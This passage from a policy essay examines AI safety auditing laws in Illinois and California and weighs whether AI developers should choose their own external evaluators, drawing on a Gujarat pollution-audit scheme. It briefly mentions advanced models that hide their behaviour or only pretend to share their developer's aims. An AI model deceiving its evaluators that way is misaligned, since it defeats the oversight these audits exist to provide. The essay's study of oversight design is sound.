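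The scope of the audit also limits its value. According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports on whether the developer complied with the part of the law on safety frameworks, and recommends improvements. Developers write these frameworks, so an honest auditor in Illinois might report full compliance with one that requires too little. In Gujarat the government had set the pollution limit, so an honest auditor could show that a plant exceeded it.

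In Illinois, a developer's employees can report problems that a poorly chosen auditor missed or played down. Large developers must run an anonymous reporting process and give summaries to their officers and directors every quarter. Employees can also use a hotline at the attorney general's office.

### Approved examiners in California

California has taken a different approach with two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2026. Under SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, a state agency will oversee "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems. The California State Senate describes the framework as voluntary, with requirements for the organisations' expertise. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity.

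State approval can keep obviously unqualified or compromised examiners out of the market. But developers can still decide whether to seek an assessment, and if they can choose among approved organisations, they may look for the most lenient one. In Gujarat, auditors underreported pollution even though they were part of an official scheme.

Approval would be a stronger safeguard if examiners could lose it for inaccurate work. An earlier version of SB 813, which the California State Assembly analysed, would have created a commission to set standards and develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors. The final law gives this work to the existing Government Operations Agency. If the agency checks assessments and acts against careless organisations, it will raise q and P in the model, so that an examiner loses more by misleading the public than by losing a client.

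AB 1405 may have little immediate effect on developers of advanced models. A 2025 draft of the bill on Legiplex covered only audits that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. California, unlike Illinois, does not require such audits of these developers. The bill's registry could become more useful if the legislature adds that requirement later.

### The case for company choice

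Developers have serious reasons to want a say in who evaluates them. In late 2026 no American law required them to let evaluators see a model in training, so a company that disliked an evaluator could refuse access. METR has a place at Anthropic because Anthropic wanted it there. Insisting on an outside appointment before any law required one might have produced an evaluator that was more independent but had no access to the models.

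Security is another reason for a company to choose its own evaluators. Evaluators at OpenAI can receive source code, training data and unreleased versions of models, which rivals and foreign governments would like to have. Someone who measures smoke at a factory learns little worth stealing by comparison. An AI company therefore has good grounds to vet evaluators and to reject someone who also works for a competitor.

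Qualified evaluators are also scarce. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because many firms could take the same standard measurements, but only a handful of small organisations can investigate whether an advanced model is hiding its behaviour. Anthropic lists expertise first among its requirements, including knowledge of how tests go wrong when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. An assigned evaluator who missed such pretence could do more harm than a friendly one who noticed it, because people would trust the result.

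These arguments are a better case for letting a company object to a candidate for a stated reason than for letting it choose the evaluator. Another body could list capable evaluators, let the developer exclude any that pose a specific security risk, and assign one of the rest. Developers could pay into a common fund, as in Gujarat, so that none paid its own examiner directly. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests that competing developers can trust the same organisation with sensitive material.

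A company could also give the choice of evaluator to another body within its own structure. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is a good candidate, because its trustees hold no shares and need good information about safety to judge the directors they elect. If the trustees only approved an evaluator proposed by management, their influence would be limited, since management would still decide which names they saw. They would have more influence if the evaluator reported to them privately and management needed their consent to end or cut back the work. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could take the same role.

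Checking an evaluator's work is worthwhile even if the company still chooses the evaluator. A second team could repeat a random part of each evaluation and publish any large disagreement, much as the technical staff in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. This would expose the company's secrets to more people and take up the time of scarce experts, but it would need far fewer of them than a full second evaluation. Evaluators would also have reason to be careful with the whole evaluation if they didn't know which part would be repeated.
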